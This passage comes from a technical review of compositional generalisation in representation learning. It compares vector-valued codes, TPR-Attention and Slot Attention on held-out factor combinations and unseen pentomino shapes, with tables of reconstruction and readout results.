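Two further conditions prevent the theorem from applying to ordinary images. First, the output must have exactly as many numbers as there are factors, so an image generated from ten factors would have only ten numbers. Second, the distance between two outputs must keep pace with the distance between their factor values, however far apart these are. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so images can't satisfy this condition for a factor with no upper limit. The paper reports no experiments testing whether the method works when these conditions fail.

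### Codes with more room for each factor

The remaining structures have no comparable proof. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) examines the effect of representing each factor with a vector instead of a single number. It converts three models to vectors: FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and SAE, an autoencoder that relies on its decoder's structure instead of a disentanglement penalty. It also converts VCT, a transformer that used vectors, to single numbers.

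The researchers used Xu and colleagues' test, including its random split, and trained linear readouts on 500 labelled images. Each cell gives R² for numerical factors, then accuracy for categorical ones, both as percentages.

| Model | 3D Shapes: single numbers | 3D Shapes: vectors | MPI3D: single numbers | MPI3D: vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 46 / 39 | 88 / 96 | 30 / 39 | 53 / 71 |
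| β-TCVAE | 45 / 47 | 87 / 98 | 32 / 45 | 67 / 78 |
| SAE | 72 / 90 | 95 / 98 | 55 / 77 | 87 / 88 |
| VCT | 56 / 58 | 91 / 80 | 39 / 69 | 70 / 77 |

Vectors helped every model, but better disentanglement doesn't explain the gain. On 3D Shapes, DCI fell from 0.65 to 0.31 for β-TCVAE and from 0.87 to 0.63 for SAE, even as their readouts improved. The score barely changed for VCT and rose only for FactorVAE.

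A more likely explanation is that the codes could hold more information. Readouts improved when the researchers increased the vector size from 1 to 32, but they also improved for an ordinary autoencoder, with no vectors assigned to factors, when its code grew by the same amount. Emergent-language models had also improved with longer messages.

The two converted VAEs also had a weaker penalty on information. For a unit with D means μ_j and one shared spread σ, the exact penalty is

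KL = (D/2) · [ (1/D) Σ_j μ_j² + σ² − 1 − ln σ² ]

The study left out the factor D in front of the penalty to keep the loss comparable with that of the original models. With 64 numbers per vector, this makes the penalty 1/64 of its exact value. Xu and colleagues had already found that weaker penalties helped linear readouts.

The researchers also checked whether extra dimensions alone inflate the scores. They repeated each number in a trained code or multiplied it by a random vector, and the scores stayed the same. This rules out a flaw in the measurement, but not an effect of capacity, because copying a number adds no information.

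The random split was also as mild as the one in Xu and colleagues' study, so the results don't show whether longer codes would help when a pair of values is missing altogether.

### Attaching values to roles

*TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (August 2026) directly addresses missing pairs. It uses tensor product representations (TPRs), which store an object as a set of roles, such as colour and shape, each with a value. In the simplest case, the object is a table O with one row per role. If r is a list with a 1 for the chosen role and 0 elsewhere, then rᵀO is that role's row, and the outer product r ⊗ v is a table with the value v in that row and zeros in the others.

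The test is a version of the composition task from Montero and colleagues. With O₁ as the original object and O₂ as the one that supplies the new factor, the correct answer is

O₃ = O₁ − r ⊗ (rᵀO₁) + r ⊗ (rᵀO₂)

If O₁ is a red heart, O₂ is a blue square and r selects shape, the formula removes "heart", inserts "square" and leaves "red" unchanged. The same operation works for any pair of values, so a model that learns it does not have to be trained on every combination. TPR-Attention builds these steps into an attention layer that learns from the instruction which role to read and what to do with its value.

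The researchers trained single layers on descriptions of dSprites objects, with random colours added. They held out large objects on the right, squares on the right, or red squares. In some tests the held-out combination was in an input, and in others it occurred only in the correct output. With four attention heads, TPR-Attention had a lower loss, averaged over five random seeds, than ordinary attention and a small residual network in every test. The researchers reported the loss but not how often each model got the right answer, so it's hard to tell how close TPR-Attention came to solving the task.

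The paper also reports better generalisation when factors interact, but the interaction is different from that in the image studies. The researchers added a component to each description that mixed two factors, such as shape and colour, while the original factors kept their own roles. In an image of a square on the right, however, shape and position are available only in mixed form, and the encoder has to separate them.

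The TPR-Attention layer received the true factor values, so the experiment skipped inferring them from images, the step at which earlier models had failed. The paper suggests adding a learned encoder, since other work has recovered disentangled factors from images. But Montero and colleagues found in 2022 that even highly disentangled encoders misplaced the codes of held-out combinations. With such an encoder, TPR-Attention would recombine the wrong values, even if the recombination itself were perfect.

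### Slot Attention and the properties of one object

The most important test for these failures is whether an object-centric model can recombine the properties of a single object from pixels. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024) ran this test in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*. They tested Slot Attention on the 3D Shapes split where earlier models had failed, which has no oblongs in the upper half of the hue scale. On dSprites, they removed half the rotations of the heart. They compared Slot Attention with a Wasserstein autoencoder, using squared pixel error.

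| Held-out combination | Slot Attention: training | Slot Attention: held out | Autoencoder: training | Autoencoder: held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oblong in the upper hues | 1.63 | 9.76 | 18.66 | 180.34 |
| Heart at new rotations | 1.50 | 3.06 | 7.10 | 14.20 |

On 3D Shapes, reconstructions with an error below 20 are usually indistinguishable from the originals, so Slot Attention succeeded on the oblongs. Montero and colleagues credit its built-in information about position and the way it draws each object separately. The decoder may also help because it outputs a mask and a set of colours for each slot, then multiplies them, so it can combine a familiar outline with a familiar hue in the last step. That would be an example of parts joined by a known function.

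The model reconstructed the hearts with roughly the right shape and rotation but with visible faults, even though their error was below 10, where dSprites reconstructions usually look perfect. Montero and colleagues suspected that the model lacked some of the pieces it needed. The notch at the top of a heart looks different at each angle, and no other shape in the dataset has one.

To test this, they built a dataset from the 12 pentominoes, shapes made of five equal squares. All have straight edges and right angles, so a new rotation of one shape contains only local features that already appeared in other shapes. The dataset has 960,000 combinations of shape, size, rotation and position. They used a simplified model with a single slot that separates the object from the background, and held out half the rotations of four shapes. Its error rose from 1.11 to 2.15, while the autoencoder's rose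 from 5.30 to 10.55.

However, the code was much less useful than the pictures suggest. A readout identified the shape with 97.7% accuracy on familiar combinations but only 49.9% on the held-out rotations, and it had to be non-linear even for familiar images. The model could redraw a shape at a new angle, but the readout often couldn't identify the shape from its code. This is still a failure for anyone who needs the code to identify objects.

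The question-answering results in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* are more encouraging for object-centric codes, although all three datasets were synthetic.

### Objects whose shape was never in training

The table compares the structures by the kind of novelty they address. "Proved" means that the result holds under the conditions given above.

| Structure | Novelty it covers | What it needs besides images | Does it help with an unseen shape? |
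|---|---|---|---|
| Additive decoder | New combinations of whole objects, for the decoder (proved and tested) | The division of the code into slots | No |
| Additive decoder with consistency loss | The same, for the encoder as well (proved and tested) | The division of the code into slots | No |
| Limited interactions between slots | New combinations of objects that affect each other simply (proved) | The division into slots and a limit on interactions | No |
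| Shifted environments | Rare combinations and distant values (proved) | Environment labels and the size of each shift | No |
| Vector-valued codes | New combinations of familiar pairs (tested) | A few labels for the readout | Not tested |
| TPR-Attention | New pairs of values (tested) | The true factor values | No, because the list of shapes is fixed |
| Slot Attention and its single-slot version | New pairs within one object (tested) | Training shapes that contain all the local features | It can redraw some, but its code is untested |

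The proofs exclude new shapes because they work by applying what a model has learned about each part to new combinations, so every part has to occur in training. Shifted environments allow values far from those in training, but only along a continuous factor, and shapes such as squares and triangles don't lie along one.

In the table, only the pentomino results directly test unseen shapes. Montero and colleagues removed whole shapes from training and measured how well the single-slot model reconstructed them. The error was 2.47 with one shape held out and 2.63 with three, not far above the training errors of 1.65 and 1.29. With six held out, it rose to 6.37. Each result comes from one random seed.

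The model evidently built new shapes from familiar edges and corners, which is a form of reuse at a smaller scale than the factors. But an autoencoder can redraw a new shape by storing where its edges are, without representing the shape separately from its rotation or position. The weak readouts on held-out rotations suggest the model may have done this.

A few-shot test like Hosoya's, with one example of each unseen shape, would settle the question. The slot encodes rotation and position as well as shape, so the tester would first have to find a part of the code that doesn't change with either, using only the training shapes. The twelve pentominoes are too few for a demanding test, because with three held out, guessing would succeed a third of the time. The 35 shapes made of six squares have the same kinds of edges and corners, and there are enough of them for both training and testing.
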